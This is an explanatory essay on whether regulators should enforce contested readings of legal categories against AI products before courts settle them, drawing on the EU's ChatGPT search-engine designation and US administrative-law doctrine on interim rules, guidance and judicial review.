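# Should regulators act before courts settle how AI fits existing legal categories?

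## The problem of old legal categories and new technology

Most of the laws that regulators apply to artificial intelligence were written to govern something else. These laws rely on statutory categories, which are defined words, such as "device", "export" or "employee", that determine which rules apply. When a new technology arrives, someone has to decide whether a chatbot that looks things up on the web is a "search engine", whether a company "exports" an AI model when a customer abroad uses it over the internet, or whether a program can be the "author" of a picture. A government agency usually faces such questions well before an appellate court does, meaning a court above trial level whose decisions bind the lower courts in its territory. The agency can act on its own reading or wait. If it acts while affected parties dispute that reading and no appellate court has confirmed it, it acts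 on a contested legal premise.

This problem is much older than AI. Bennett Moses (2007) notes in *Recurring Dilemmas* that American lawyers had two treatises on the legal problems of railways by 1858. A century later, they were arguing over whether a computer print-out could serve as evidence and whether software was "tangible personal property" for sales tax. Bennett Moses identifies four types of problem: a new technology may need its own law, existing rules may be unclear when applied to it, they may cover too much or too little, or they may rest on a premise that no longer holds.

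### How a category works

In 1944 the US Supreme Court upheld a finding by the National Labor Relations Board, the federal labour agency, that the grown men who sold Hearst's papers as "newsboys" were "employees". Their job had not changed, but the classification gave them the chance to bargain collectively with Hearst, as the Congressional Research Service recounts in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024).

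The European Union's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, has the same structure. Article 3(j), reproduced in Prighter's *General Provisions*, defines an online search engine as a service that lets users enter queries to search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format". Once a search engine has 45 million monthly users in the EU and the European Commission has designated it, the operator must assess and reduce the risks it poses, including those to minors, elections and public security. It must also submit to independent audits and share data with researchers, and fines for failure can reach 6% of worldwide turnover, as Hajdari (2026) reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. OpenAI had disclosed about 159 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search function, well above the threshold, so the dispute was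 over whether ChatGPT counted as a search engine. On 31 August 2026 the Commission decided that it did, which made OpenAI subject to all of these duties. Classifying ChatGPT as a platform would have brought a liability shield as well as these duties, according to Stan (2026) in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*.

New technologies often fit more than one legal category, or none. In *Structuring Techlaw*, Crootof and Ard (2021) borrow a classroom example: someone invents the houseboat in a country with separate rules for houses and boats. Cryptocurrency raises the same problem, since different American regulators have treated it as a currency, a security and a commodity, each with its own obligations. Home-printed guns raise the opposite problem. US federal law requires a licence from people who make firearms for sale or distribution, so a person who prints one for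 personal use falls outside the definition of a manufacturer.

Whether a case looks like an overlap or a gap depends partly on who is describing it. Crootof and Ard observe that people who want existing law clarified benefit from describing an overlap, while those who want a new law benefit from describing a gap. A company that wants to avoid the old rules also has good reason to describe the case as a gap.

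### Three kinds of doubt

People who disagree about a legal category often have different doubts in mind, and Crootof and Ard distinguish three. A doubt about application is about whether an existing rule covers the new technology, such as whether speed limits that legislators wrote for human drivers apply to a driverless car. A normative doubt is about whether the rule makes sense if it does apply. A speed limit that exists because people react slowly may be pointless for a machine, but one that exists to save fuel is as useful as before. An institutional doubt is about who should decide. Courts can extend the old limit to the new car, but they cannot write a traffic code. Legislatures can write one but have less expertise than an agency, and the highway safety agency has more expertise in roads than in robotics.

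For an agency, institutional doubt is usually about whether the legislature gave it any power over the technology. In the United States that question became harder for agencies in June 2024, when the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright*. Until then courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Now judges decide the meaning themselves, though they may still give the agency's view some weight. *As technology races forward* (2024), a commentary from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, warns about the consequences for AI. It calls agencies the "first line of defense" and argues that the Court has badly weakened them. That is one side's view, and the Congressional Research Service more cautiously treats it as an open question whether agencies will lose more cases.

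Even when there is a reasonable answer to how an existing law applies to a new technology, people can doubt whether the law should apply that way. One group of experts considered whether the law of war, which forbids attacks on civilian "objects", protects civilian data. They concluded that it does not, because nobody can see or touch data. On that reading, an army may destroy a bank's digital records even though it may not destroy a bank branch.

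Waiting for a court helps with only part of the problem. An appellate ruling can settle whether an existing legal category covers a new technology and whether the agency has the power it claims. It will rarely fix rules that don't suit the technology. Judges sometimes reject a plausible reading because it leads to absurd results, but rewriting the rules is work for the legislature, or for an agency with discretion to adjust them.

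All three doubts apply to ChatGPT, but to different degrees. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, find the question of application easy when the chatbot searches the live web and harder when it answers from what it learned in training. Institutional doubt is slight, because the Act gives the Commission the power to designate. The normative doubt remains unresolved. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions to be answered only as the Commission's supervision proceeds.

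### What an agency can do

An agency that has reached a view on a category can put it into effect in several ways, or keep it to itself.

- A legislative rule is an agency rule with the force of law, which the agency normally adopts after publishing a proposal and taking public comments.
- An interim final rule is a legislative rule that takes effect at once, with the comments coming afterwards.
- Guidance is a statement of how the agency reads the law or means to use its discretion, and it lacks the force of law.
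- An enforcement action is a proceeding against a particular party for breaking a statute or rule, in which the agency's reading forms part of its case.
- An individual order or letter applies the law to one named party, for example by telling a company that it needs a licence.
- Deliberate inaction is a choice to leave the question unanswered, by an agency that knows about it and could take it up.

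The Commission's designation of ChatGPT was an individual order. The Commission could instead have issued the same reading of "search engine" as guidance for every chatbot company, though guidance would have had less immediate force. The form of the decision also affects how soon an opponent can challenge it in court and which legal tests the judges apply.

### From a dispute to an appellate ruling

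A legal category comes before a court either because an agency has acted or because private parties dispute the category's meaning. In the United States, the next step depends on the statute. For some agencies, Congress sends challenges straight to a federal court of appeals, which lawyers call direct review. In the year to September 2025, the median case of this kind took 13.7 months from docketing to the last opinion, according to U.S. Courts' *Table B-4C*. The median was 8.5 months in the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and 17.1 months in the D.C. Circuit, which hears many of the challenges to national rules.

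Other challenges begin in a district court, the federal trial court. The median civil case in the Washington, D.C., district court ended after 7.7 months, according to U.S. Courts' *Table C-5*. (The national median of 15.6 months is of little use here, because about 148,000 of the 355,000 cases came from a single Florida district where the median was almost four years.) The Washington figure includes cases that the parties dropped or settled, so it understates how long contested cases take. Appealed cases take longer. Excluding criminal cases and prisoners' petitions, the median time from the first filing in the lower court to the appeals court's last opinion was 30.4 months, and the median for the appeal alone was 11.5 months, according to *Table B-4A*.

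If an agency acts today and its opponents sue at once, it might therefore expect an appellate ruling in a little over a year if the case goes directly to an appeals court, or in about two and a half years if it starts in a trial court. OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT in October 2024. If somebody had sued in an American trial court that month over which legal category it belonged to, a case moving at the median pace would produce an appellate ruling in the spring of 2027.

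A judge can act sooner by issuing a stay, an order that suspends the agency's action while the case is pending. But a stay is based on a provisional view of the law and does not settle what the category means.

One appellate ruling may not settle a legal question for the whole country. Each regional court of appeals binds only the lower courts in its own territory, and a second court may read the same word differently. Lawyers call this a circuit split, and a company that operates nationally is then subject to both readings. The Supreme Court can end a split, but it chooses its cases and takes roughly one petition in a hundred. *Loper Bright* took more than four years to reach a Supreme Court decision. Fishing companies sued in 2020 over a federal rule that made herring boats pay for the inspectors who collected data on their catch. The trial court ruled in 2021, the appeals court in August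 2022 and the Supreme Court in June 2024.

In principle, the route through the courts is shorter in the EU. A company can challenge a Commission decision in the General Court in Luxembourg, then appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice, whose interpretation applies in every member state.

### When nobody brings the case

None of these periods begins until somebody sues. Federal courts in the United States decide disputes between parties with something at stake and do not give advice on what a statute might mean. If an agency has issued no rule, order or letter, the companies it regulates have nothing to challenge, and people who wanted the agency to act will have difficulty getting a court to compel it. If an agency says it is waiting for the courts, its inaction may be preventing the case it is waiting for.

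A court may still rule, but the ruling may come late and in a private suit whose facts no regulator would have picked. In 1998 Congress banned trade in tools for unlocking copyrighted works. It had physical "black box" devices in mind, but hackers put code on the internet instead. In the first case under the ban, as Crootof and Ard recount, film studios sued an accused hacker, who argued that distributing code for unlocking DVDs was protected speech. The court upheld the ban, but it had to work out how far computer code counts as speech from the facts of that one dispute.

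A court may also never rule on the question. Drivers sued Uber in California in 2013, claiming to be employees, and the parties settled in 2019 without a final decision on that claim.

Whether regulators act first also affects who has to seek a change in the law. Crootof and Ard point out that this burden falls on the people a technology harms when regulators hold back, and on those who profit from it when regulators take precautions. A few large companies can usually organise more easily than a scattered public, so a mistaken restriction is probably more likely to be challenged in court than a mistaken failure to act. Agencies therefore have a reason not to treat inaction as neutral.

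Eight disputes show how differently these choices can turn out. Three concern older technologies: the US Commerce Department's licensing of radio stations between 1912 and 1927, the Federal Communications Commission's long argument over broadband, and the Food and Drug Administration's treatment of e-cigarettes and laboratory tests. The other five concern AI and involve copyright and patent offices, Italy's data protection authority, the European Commission's search-engine decision, US export controls on access to models, and the American consumer and communications regulators whose interpretations bear on state AI laws. The agencies' responses range from interim final rules on exports to decades of deliberate inaction on laboratory tests. Italy's regulator acted first, whereas the American copyright question reached court because an applicant sued after a refusal. Courts have upheld some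 of the agencies' interpretations and rejected others, and a few have yet to come before an appellate judge.

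## How courts treat interim rules, guidance and agency readings of the law

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) sets the default procedures for US federal agencies and the tests judges apply when someone challenges an agency's action in court. It lets an agency quickly put a contested reading of a statutory category into effect, but the faster routes either carry less legal force or leave the agency more vulnerable to legal challenge.

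### Interim final rules

An agency that makes a legislative rule in the ordinary way must also answer the significant comments and then wait at least 30 days before the final rule takes effect. The agency may skip the notice and the comments if it "for good cause finds" that they would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest", and it must give its reasons in the rule. Interim final rules usually rest on this exception, although the APA never mentions them and agencies devised the form themselves. (The APA also exempts some subjects altogether, including military and foreign affairs, and export controls have an exemption of their own.)

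Comments are "unnecessary" only when a change is trivial or the agency has no choice about its content. An agency can't use this ground once the public takes a real interest, so it is of little use when people dispute the agency's reading of the law. The other two grounds are for emergencies, and Seidenfeld (2023), in *Rethinking the Good Cause Exception to Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, notes that they overlap in meaning and practice.

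The Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025) collects decisions on when an emergency gives an agency good cause to skip public comment. Judges let the Federal Aviation Administration do so for helicopter safety rules after seven fatal accidents in nine months, and the health department before an expected surge of COVID-19. They have rejected emergency claims when agencies offered no evidence or created the rush themselves by waiting six to eight months. An agency that watches a new technology for two years and then declares an emergency would therefore have a weak case. In *California v. Azar* (2018), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also held that wanting to end legal uncertainty sooner is not good cause by itself.

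Agencies sometimes argue that companies would exploit the comment period. During the 1970s oil crisis, judges accepted this argument for price controls, because producers could raise prices or hold back crude as soon as they heard about the planned controls. The D.C. Circuit rejected it for gas pipeline projects, which take a long time to plan. A regulator who fears that companies will rush out a product during the comment period would need evidence that they could and would do so.

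The leading modern case concerned diesel engines. In 2001 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered a 95% cut in nitrogen oxide emissions from heavy-duty engines, effective in 2010. Most manufacturers spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a technology that met the standard. Navistar chose a technology that did not meet it, and kept selling engines by using saved emission credits. In October 2011 it told EPA that the credits would run out the following year. In January 2012 EPA responded with an interim final rule that let manufacturers sell non-compliant engines if they paid a penalty of $1,919 per engine.

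Navistar's competitors sued. In *Mack Trucks, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Brown (2012), writing for the D.C. Circuit, rejected every ground that EPA offered for skipping public comment. The only emergency was Navistar's, and it resulted from the company's own business decision. The competitors' keen interest in the rule showed that comments were not unnecessary. Under the statute, the public-interest ground depends on whether taking comments would do harm, but EPA had considered whether skipping them would. The court also held that the rule's temporary status was no excuse, because otherwise agencies could issue short-lived rules without comment for any plausible reason. It vacated the rule in June, less than five months after EPA issued it.

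Vacating the interim rule helped Navistar's competitors less than one might expect. EPA took comments and within three months issued a replacement with higher penalties (D.C. Circuit, 2013). By the time Navistar's certificates under the interim rule expired with the 2012 model year, it had used the rule to sell engines in competition with those of its rivals. The D.C. Circuit (2013) vacated the replacement too, because EPA had given the public inadequate notice of it.

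A looming shortage of money can in principle justify issuing a rule without first taking public comment, but the agency has to prove the emergency. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs a fund that pays companies by the minute to caption telephone calls for people with hearing loss. One of them, Sorenson, gave its captioning phones away, usage jumped, and in January 2013 the FCC issued interim rules because it feared the fund would run out. Brown (2014), again writing for the D.C. Circuit, in *Sorenson Communications Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, did not defer to the FCC on whether it had good cause to skip comment. The FCC had not shown when the money would run out, whether that would happen before a comment period could end, or why it couldn't raise contributions temporarily.

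By then the FCC had taken comments and made most of the interim rules permanent, but the court still struck down the interim order, along with two of the permanent rules. One of those rules required users to pay at least $75 for a phone. The FCC had no evidence that this would deter fraud, or that there was any fraud to deter, and it drew much of its justification from its own interim order. Sorenson could still challenge the interim order after the final rules replaced it, because the company had lost payments in the meantime.

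The Supreme Court made it easier for agencies to defend final rules that follow interim ones in *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020). In 2017, federal departments issued interim final rules that let employers with religious or moral objections leave contraception out of their health plans, then took comments and issued final rules. The appeals court had examined whether the departments considered the comments with an open mind, but the Supreme Court found no such test in the APA. It treated the interim rules' request for comments as equivalent to a proposal and held that any technical error was harmless. It did not decide whether the departments had good cause to issue the interim rules before taking comments.

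Squillace (2024), in *Best Practices for Agency Use of the Good Cause Exemption for Rulemaking*, argues that this was a mistake because the Court's reasoning would let an agency issue every rule as an interim final rule and never show good cause. The Congressional Research Service describes a narrower effect, in which a final rule that follows an interim one now has considerable protection from procedural challenges. Either way, the interim rule remains vulnerable until the agency replaces it. The decision also helps only with procedural defects, so an agency can fix a missing comment period by taking comments later, but not a wrong reading of the statute.

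Many agencies that ask for comments after issuing a rule never follow up. *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) is a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. It found that agencies issued 568 major rules between 2003 and 2010, about 35% of them without a prior proposal. Major rules typically have an annual economic effect of $100 million or more. In GAO's sample, agencies cited good cause for 77% of the major rules that had no prior proposal. GAO looked closely at 123 of these rules. Agencies had asked for comments on 77, but for 26 of those they neither responded nor issued a follow-up rule. One of the 26 defined a "pre-existing condition" for the 2010 health care law, and agencies did not respond to the 4,627 comments on it.

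GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) covers 116 major interim final rules from January 2013 to January 2025. Agencies now ask for comments almost every time, but they had not followed 64 of the 116 with a final rule. Some of these were pandemic measures, so the pattern may be weaker in ordinary regulation. GAO did not judge whether the claims of good cause were sound, so we can't infer from its figures how many of these rules would have survived a lawsuit.

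The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) is a federal agency that recommends better procedures to other agencies. Since 1995, it has encouraged interim final rules where taking comments beforehand is impracticable or against the public interest. ACUS's *Public Engagement in Agency Rulemaking Under the Good Cause Exemption* (2024) recommends that agencies allow at least 30 days for comments, and usually 60 for major rules. It suggests inviting comments on the claim of good cause as well as on the rule, and consulting people informally beforehand where possible. Agencies should then, as quickly as their resources allow, publish a final rule that answers the significant comments. These recommendations are not binding. A bill in the 2023–24 Congress would have gone further and made interim rules expire after 180 days unless the agency had started an ordinary rulemaking.

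### Guidance, and why firms obey it

Agencies issue two main kinds of guidance. They use interpretive rules to explain what the law means and policy statements to explain how they plan to use their discretion. They can issue either without taking public comments.

An agency can replace an interpretive rule without public comment, just as it can issue one. In 2006 the US Labor Department said that mortgage-loan officers were "administrative" employees, a category with no right to overtime pay. In 2010 it decided that they were not, both times without taking comments. Precedent in the D.C. Circuit required notice and comment before an agency reversed a settled interpretation. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement, because agencies don't need comments to issue interpretive rules in the first place. But the Court added that these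 rules do not have the force of law. If a company refuses to comply, the agency has to persuade a judge that the statute or regulation behind the guidance already requires what the agency wants.

A document labeled as guidance can still bind people. EPA had issued guidance on how often factories and power stations must monitor their emissions, with a closing paragraph saying that it created no legal obligations. State officials who issued permits nevertheless had little choice but to apply it. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), the D.C. Circuit looked at how EPA used the document. Because EPA treated it as controlling in the field and expected companies and states to comply, the court found that it was in practice a binding rule issued without notice and comment, and set it aside.

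The usual advice to agencies is therefore to leave room for exceptions. Squillace gives the example of a federal policy on gas shortages, which set priorities for cutting deliveries but let pipeline companies propose a different plan. This can be awkward to manage because a head office issues guidance partly so that its inspectors will treat similar cases alike, which requires binding them to some extent. *Agency Control and Internally Binding Norms*, a note in the Yale Law Journal, points out that some courts have not let guidance bind even low-level officials.

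Companies often follow guidance whatever its legal status. The best evidence on why comes from *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind*, for which the Yale law professor Parrillo interviewed 135 people from agencies, industries and non-governmental organisations. Parrillo (2018) told a House committee that the study covered documents that are not supposed to bind anyone. These included all policy statements, and interpretive rules to the extent that interviewees thought of them as non-binding. Both officials' understanding and the case law are confused on whether interpretive rules are binding.

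Parrillo found that whether a company follows guidance depends largely on its relationship with its regulator. A company that needs approval before selling a product has strong reasons to follow guidance, because arguing would delay approval. So does a company under constant inspection, which wants the inspectors' goodwill across hundreds of small decisions. In other industries, companies mainly fear an enforcement case, because the accusation alone can ruin them. Compliance staff, many of whom come from the agencies or share their outlook, also tend to favour following guidance.

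Officials were rigid about guidance because exceptions cause trouble. Competitors complain of favouritism, other companies ask for the same treatment, and someone has to find time to explain in writing why this case is different. Officials mostly did not seem to be using guidance to evade rulemaking. Interviews can uncover reasons for rigidity but are poor at measuring how common they are, so the study does not show what share of guidance companies obey.

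If Parrillo is right, the same guidance will affect AI companies differently. A company that needs Food and Drug Administration approval for a diagnostic tool will probably follow the agency's reading even if its lawyers think it is wrong, while a chatbot company that needs no licence can wait and see. If every company complies, none will sue, so a contested reading can govern an industry for years without reaching an appellate court.

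### When a company can sue

A company that wants to challenge an agency's reading must first show that the agency's action is final. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the agency must have finished its decision-making, and the action must determine rights or obligations or have legal consequences. Policy statements and warning letters often fail the second requirement.

Companies can sometimes challenge an agency's formal decision about a legal category before the agency enforces it. A company in Minnesota wanted to mine peat on land that the Army Corps of Engineers had classified as containing "waters of the United States", so the company needed a federal permit. The Corps argued that the company should either apply for the permit or dig without one and defend itself later. In *Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016), the Supreme Court let the company sue immediately. Applying for a permit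 could be long and very expensive, and digging without one risked heavy penalties.

Courts also ask whether a dispute is ripe, meaning ready for a judge. In *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967), drug companies challenged a labelling rule before anyone had enforced it. The Supreme Court considered whether the issue was fit for decision and how much hardship a delay would cause. It let the case go ahead because the question was purely legal and the companies had to either reprint their labels or risk prosecution. A purely legal dispute about what a statutory word covers is a good candidate for review if the agency has committed itself to a position, though a speech or draft policy is unlikely to be enough.

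### From Chevron to Loper Bright

For forty years, *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) gave agencies an advantage in court. The case concerned a legal category, the "stationary source" of pollution regulated by the Clean Air Act. In 1981 EPA had begun treating a whole plant as one source, and the Supreme Court upheld that reading using a two-step test. A judge first had to ask whether Congress had answered the question. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency, even if another seemed better.

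The Court extended this deference in *National Cable & Telecommunications Association v. Brand X* (2005), a case about how to classify cable broadband. It held that an agency's later reading of an ambiguous statute prevailed over an appeals court's earlier one, unless that court had held that the statute was unambiguous. An agency could therefore let private parties litigate first and still adopt a different reading afterwards.

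*Loper Bright* ended both *Chevron* deference and the *Brand X* rule, under which judges had to set aside their own precedent in favour of an agency's reading. *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (Craig, 2025) describes the majority's sharp criticism of the *Brand X* rule. In the majority's view, a statute has a "single, best meaning", fixed when Congress passed it. An appellate court's ruling now stands, at least within its territory, until the Supreme Court or Congress changes it. The Court left its earlier *Chevron* decisions in place, so agency readings it had already upheld did not automatically become invalid.

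Congress can still give an agency the power to define a term or fill in details. According to the Congressional Research Service, judges must then check only that the agency has stayed within that power and reasoned properly. Judges also continue to defer to agencies on facts and policy choices. For example, how a language model stores its training data is a question of fact, but whether the result is a "copy" is mostly a question of law.

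The change makes waiting riskier for agencies, because if an appeals court decides what a category means in a private lawsuit, the relevant agency can no longer override that decision later. But an agency can give the court its reading without issuing a rule, by filing an amicus brief, a submission from someone who is not a party to the case.

### Whether acting early earns respect

An agency's reading can still carry weight under a standard from *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944). Workers at a Texas meat-packing plant wanted overtime pay for nights they spent on the premises in case of fire. The Supreme Court said judges could take guidance from the federal official who had dealt with many similar disputes. The weight his view deserved would depend on how thorough and well reasoned it was, whether it was consistent with his other statements, and anything else that made it persuasive.

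*Loper Bright* said that respect is especially warranted for an interpretation that an agency issued at roughly the same time as the statute, which might seem to favour agencies that act early. The other factors Craig lists include whether the agency administers the statute, whether its reading has "remained consistent over time", and whether the first interpreters helped draft the law.

But "early" here means soon after the statute passed, not soon after the technology arrived. A reading of the Communications Act of 1934 that an agency announces in 2026 comes 92 years after the statute. It also has no history of consistency, unless the agency can show that it is applying a principle it has always held. If a new administration reverses the reading two years later, neither version will look consistent. The argument is stronger for recent laws, which an agency may be interpreting for the first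 time.

The Supreme Court has accepted that a statute with a fixed meaning can have new applications as the world changes, so an agency may argue that a chatbot falls within the original meaning of an old word. It will have to win that argument on its merits. A careful study of how the technology works should help the agency more than speed, because courts applying *Skidmore* give more weight to thorough and expert readings. How much it will help is uncertain, because Craig found that in the first six months after *Loper Bright*, the lower courts were already diverging over what remained of *Skidmore*.

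### Major questions

The major questions doctrine further limits ambitious readings. An agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress, and a merely plausible reading of the text is not enough. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to reject EPA's plan for shifting electricity generation from coal to gas and renewables. EPA had relied on the phrase "best system of emission reduction" in a rarely used section of the Clean Air Act. The Court was suspicious because EPA had found a new and sweeping power in an old statute, and because Congress had repeatedly declined to enact a similar programme.

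The doctrine came up again in February 2026, when the Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that a 1977 emergency law did not let the president impose tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts and two colleagues relied partly on the doctrine. The other three justices in the majority thought ordinary interpretation was enough, so there was no majority for applying it.

The major questions doctrine would clearly be a problem for an agency that claimed an old statute let it license every large AI model. It is much less likely to apply to a decision that one kind of product falls within an existing definition, although a company with a great deal at stake will probably argue that it does. The doctrine gives agencies a reason to act narrowly, since a modest reading may avoid it and a broad one may be rejected even when the statute's text supports it fairly well.

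### What a court can do to a rule

Judges deciding whether to grant a stay consider how likely the challenger is to win, whether it would suffer irreparable harm without a stay, and how a stay would affect others and the public interest.

A stay can effectively end a rule. In November 2021 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety agency, required large employers to have their staff vaccinated against COVID-19 or tested weekly. The rule covered about 84 million workers, and the agency issued it under a special emergency power without first taking comments. The Supreme Court stayed it in January 2022. The majority reasoned that Congress had authorised rules on occupational hazards, and that for most workers the virus was a general hazard of daily life. The agency withdrew the emergency rule less than two weeks later.

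If the challenger wins, the normal remedy is vacatur, which removes the rule for everyone. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2022, Chief Justice Roberts, a former D.C. Circuit judge, said that the judges there vacated agency actions "five times before breakfast". A court can instead send the rule back to the agency for repair while leaving it in force, which lawyers call remand without vacatur. According to the Congressional Research Service, judges weigh the seriousness of the defect against the disruption vacatur would cause, and they usually vacate rules issued without prior notice and comment.

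Courts sometimes leave an unlawful agency action in place. The US Department of Agriculture skipped notice and comment in 2001 when it paid sugar-beet growers in surplus sugar to plough under part of their crop. By the time the D.C. Circuit ruled against it in *Sugar Cane Growers v. Veneman* (2002), the crops were gone. "The egg has been scrambled," the court said, and it left the programme in place. An agency that acts early may therefore benefit from having made its action hard to undo. This is more likely to help an agency that made a procedural mistake than one that misread the law, because a better explanation cannot cure an action that the statute forbids.

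In *Trump v. CASA* (2025) the Supreme Court limited universal injunctions, which stop the government from enforcing a policy against anyone, including people who never sued. Federal trial judges may now generally grant an injunction only as broad as needed to give the plaintiffs complete relief. This limit matters less for agency rules, because the Court expressly left open whether the APA authorises vacatur, which sets a rule aside for everyone, and courts have continued to treat it as available. The Justice Department and some justices doubt that vacatur is lawful. If their view prevails, an agency could lose to one company and keep enforcing the same reading against others.

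Old rules can also be challenged. Plaintiffs generally have six years to sue a federal agency under the APA. Corner Post, a North Dakota truck stop and shop that opened in 2018, challenged a 2011 Federal Reserve rule on debit-card fees. The lower courts ruled that it was too late. In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the six years begin when the rule injures the plaintiff, and Corner Post could not have been injured before it opened. A start-up can therefore challenge a rule that its established competitors accepted long ago.

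Some statutes set shorter deadlines that run from the date of the agency's decision. Parties have only 60 days to challenge an FCC order directly, for instance. But such deadlines protect an agency's reading of the law less than they used to. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), a private lawsuit over unwanted faxes, the Court held that trial judges need not follow the FCC's interpretation merely because nobody had challenged it in time.

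### Regulation by lawsuit

An agency can also bring cases against individual companies instead of writing a rule. The Supreme Court approved this in *SEC v. Chenery* (1947) because an agency cannot foresee every problem and may not yet know enough to write a sound general rule. That argument has merit for a new technology.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, took this route with cryptocurrency. The question was whether a crypto token was an "investment contract" and therefore a security. Under a 1946 Supreme Court decision about Florida orange groves, an investment contract exists when people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. The SEC published a report in 2017 and a staff framework in 2019, but it relied mostly on lawsuits.

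The companies objected that they had not received the fair notice the Constitution requires before the government punishes anyone. Judges were mostly unsympathetic because the 1946 test was well known, but they disagreed on how to apply it. In July 2023 Judge Analisa Torres held that Ripple had broken the law by selling its token directly to institutions, but not by selling it anonymously on exchanges, where buyers could not know whether their money went to Ripple. Eighteen days later Judge Jed Rakoff, in the same Manhattan courthouse, rejected that distinction in a case against another crypto company, Terraform Labs, and neither ruling bound other judges.

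Meanwhile Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange, had asked the SEC to write rules. The SEC refused and sued Coinbase. In January 2025 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that the SEC had not adequately explained its refusal. The court ordered the SEC to give a better explanation but did not require it to write rules.

By then the SEC's leadership was changing. Its new leaders dropped the Coinbase case in February 2025, and in August the SEC and Ripple abandoned their appeals, leaving Ripple with a $125 million penalty. The SEC had sued Ripple more than four and a half years earlier, in December 2020, but no appeals court had decided in either case whether tokens that people buy on an exchange are securities.

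## What acting early and waiting each cost

If the SEC had never sued Ripple, the company would have avoided years of litigation, but buyers would have gone without whatever protection securities law offers them. An agency whose legal theory is disputed has to weigh losses like these against each other, even though they fall on different people at different times.

### The case for acting early

The most obvious reason to act early is that harm continues while regulators wait. If the agency's reading of the law is right, Congress has already given people a protection, but they go without it until someone applies the law.

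Delay can also make a technology harder to change. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a control dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can change it easily but can't foresee what will need changing. By the time the harms are clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

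*Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016) adds a political explanation for why American agencies act late. They need a good deal of evidence to justify a rule, so they wait while a new technology's effects are uncertain. Meanwhile, the young industry consolidates and gains political influence, and by the time the agency has its evidence, the industry can block the rule. The article proposes letting agencies impose a moratorium on a risky technology while they organise experiments to learn about it.

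Because of the major questions doctrine, an agency that waits until an industry is huge may find its reading of a statute harder to defend. Still, an industry's size shouldn't affect what a statutory word means. A judge who thinks a chatbot is a search engine should think so whether it has a thousand users or a hundred million.

A regulator that acts early also gives the courts a concrete dispute to decide. It can choose a case with clear facts and build a record on how the technology works, instead of leaving both to whoever happens to sue.

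### The case for waiting

The most obvious cost of acting early is the money companies spend complying with a rule that a court then strikes down. The diesel engine makers' spending to meet EPA's 2010 standard gives an idea of the sums a single technical rule can involve. A company can stop filing reports after it wins in court, but it can't recover the cost of a redesigned product, and a start-up that left the market because of the rule probably won't come back.

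The agency may also know too little to write a sensible rule. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that breakthroughs from the printing press to ChatGPT have repeatedly led to wonder, then fear, then legislation. Dickinson thinks the resulting laws protect established companies, suppress experiments and displace general legal principles that would have worked well enough, and would rather let courts work through new problems case by case. But courts help only after someone has been harmed and can afford to sue.

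GAO's findings on interim final rules suggest that agencies often never revisit an early rule, so a mistake in one might matter more than it would if they corrected it promptly.

Losing in court can also damage an agency's legitimacy. After a court rejects one ambitious reading of the law, companies will be more inclined to resist the next, and the public may conclude that the agency invents its own powers. An agency that reverses its position under a new administration has much the same problem, even if it never loses a case.

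If an agency acts early by stretching an old category over a new product, legislators may also have less reason to write a law that fits the product. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress may respond to *Loper Bright* with more specific statutes or clearer grants of power to agencies. Either would be a better basis for regulating AI than a disputed word from 1934. But Congress may also do nothing, so an agency that waits for legislation could wait indefinitely.

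### Threats as a middle course

In *Agency Threats*, the Columbia law professor Wu (2011) defends a way for agencies to act without making law. An agency can use warning letters, official speeches or private meetings to tell companies that it may take action against something they do or plan to do. Most legal scholars regard such threats as an abuse or a way of avoiding judges. Wu thinks they suit a rapidly changing industry, where the facts are unclear, but are much harder to justify in a settled one.

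Wu argues that the alternatives are poor in such an industry. A formal rule would rest on undeveloped facts, would probably last a long time and would invite years of litigation. Ignoring the industry "surrenders any public oversight or input" at what may be a critical period.

Brito (2014), in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, replies that this is a false dilemma. An agency that lacks facts can gather them by opening an inquiry, holding workshops or starting a rulemaking, even one it later abandons. Brito objects to threats because they give officials power without the procedures that normally restrain it. In one of Wu's own examples, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, suspected that clothing sold as bamboo was actually rayon. In January 2010 it wrote to 78 retailers threatening action over the labelling. Brito points out that nothing in the letter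 showed that the FTC had evidence against the shops that received it.

Cortez (2014), in *Regulating Disruptive Innovation*, worries instead that threats become outdated. In the late 1980s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took a tentative approach to computerised medical devices, much as Wu would later recommend. It kept that approach through a revolution in computing, and by Cortez's account the approach became counterproductive. The FCC also began with threats when it dealt with the internet, but soon turned them into binding rules and enforcement. Cortez concludes that an agency may start with a threat if it quickly follows up with something legally binding. An agency that fears acting too soon can also experiment with timing rules or other ways of enforcing the law.

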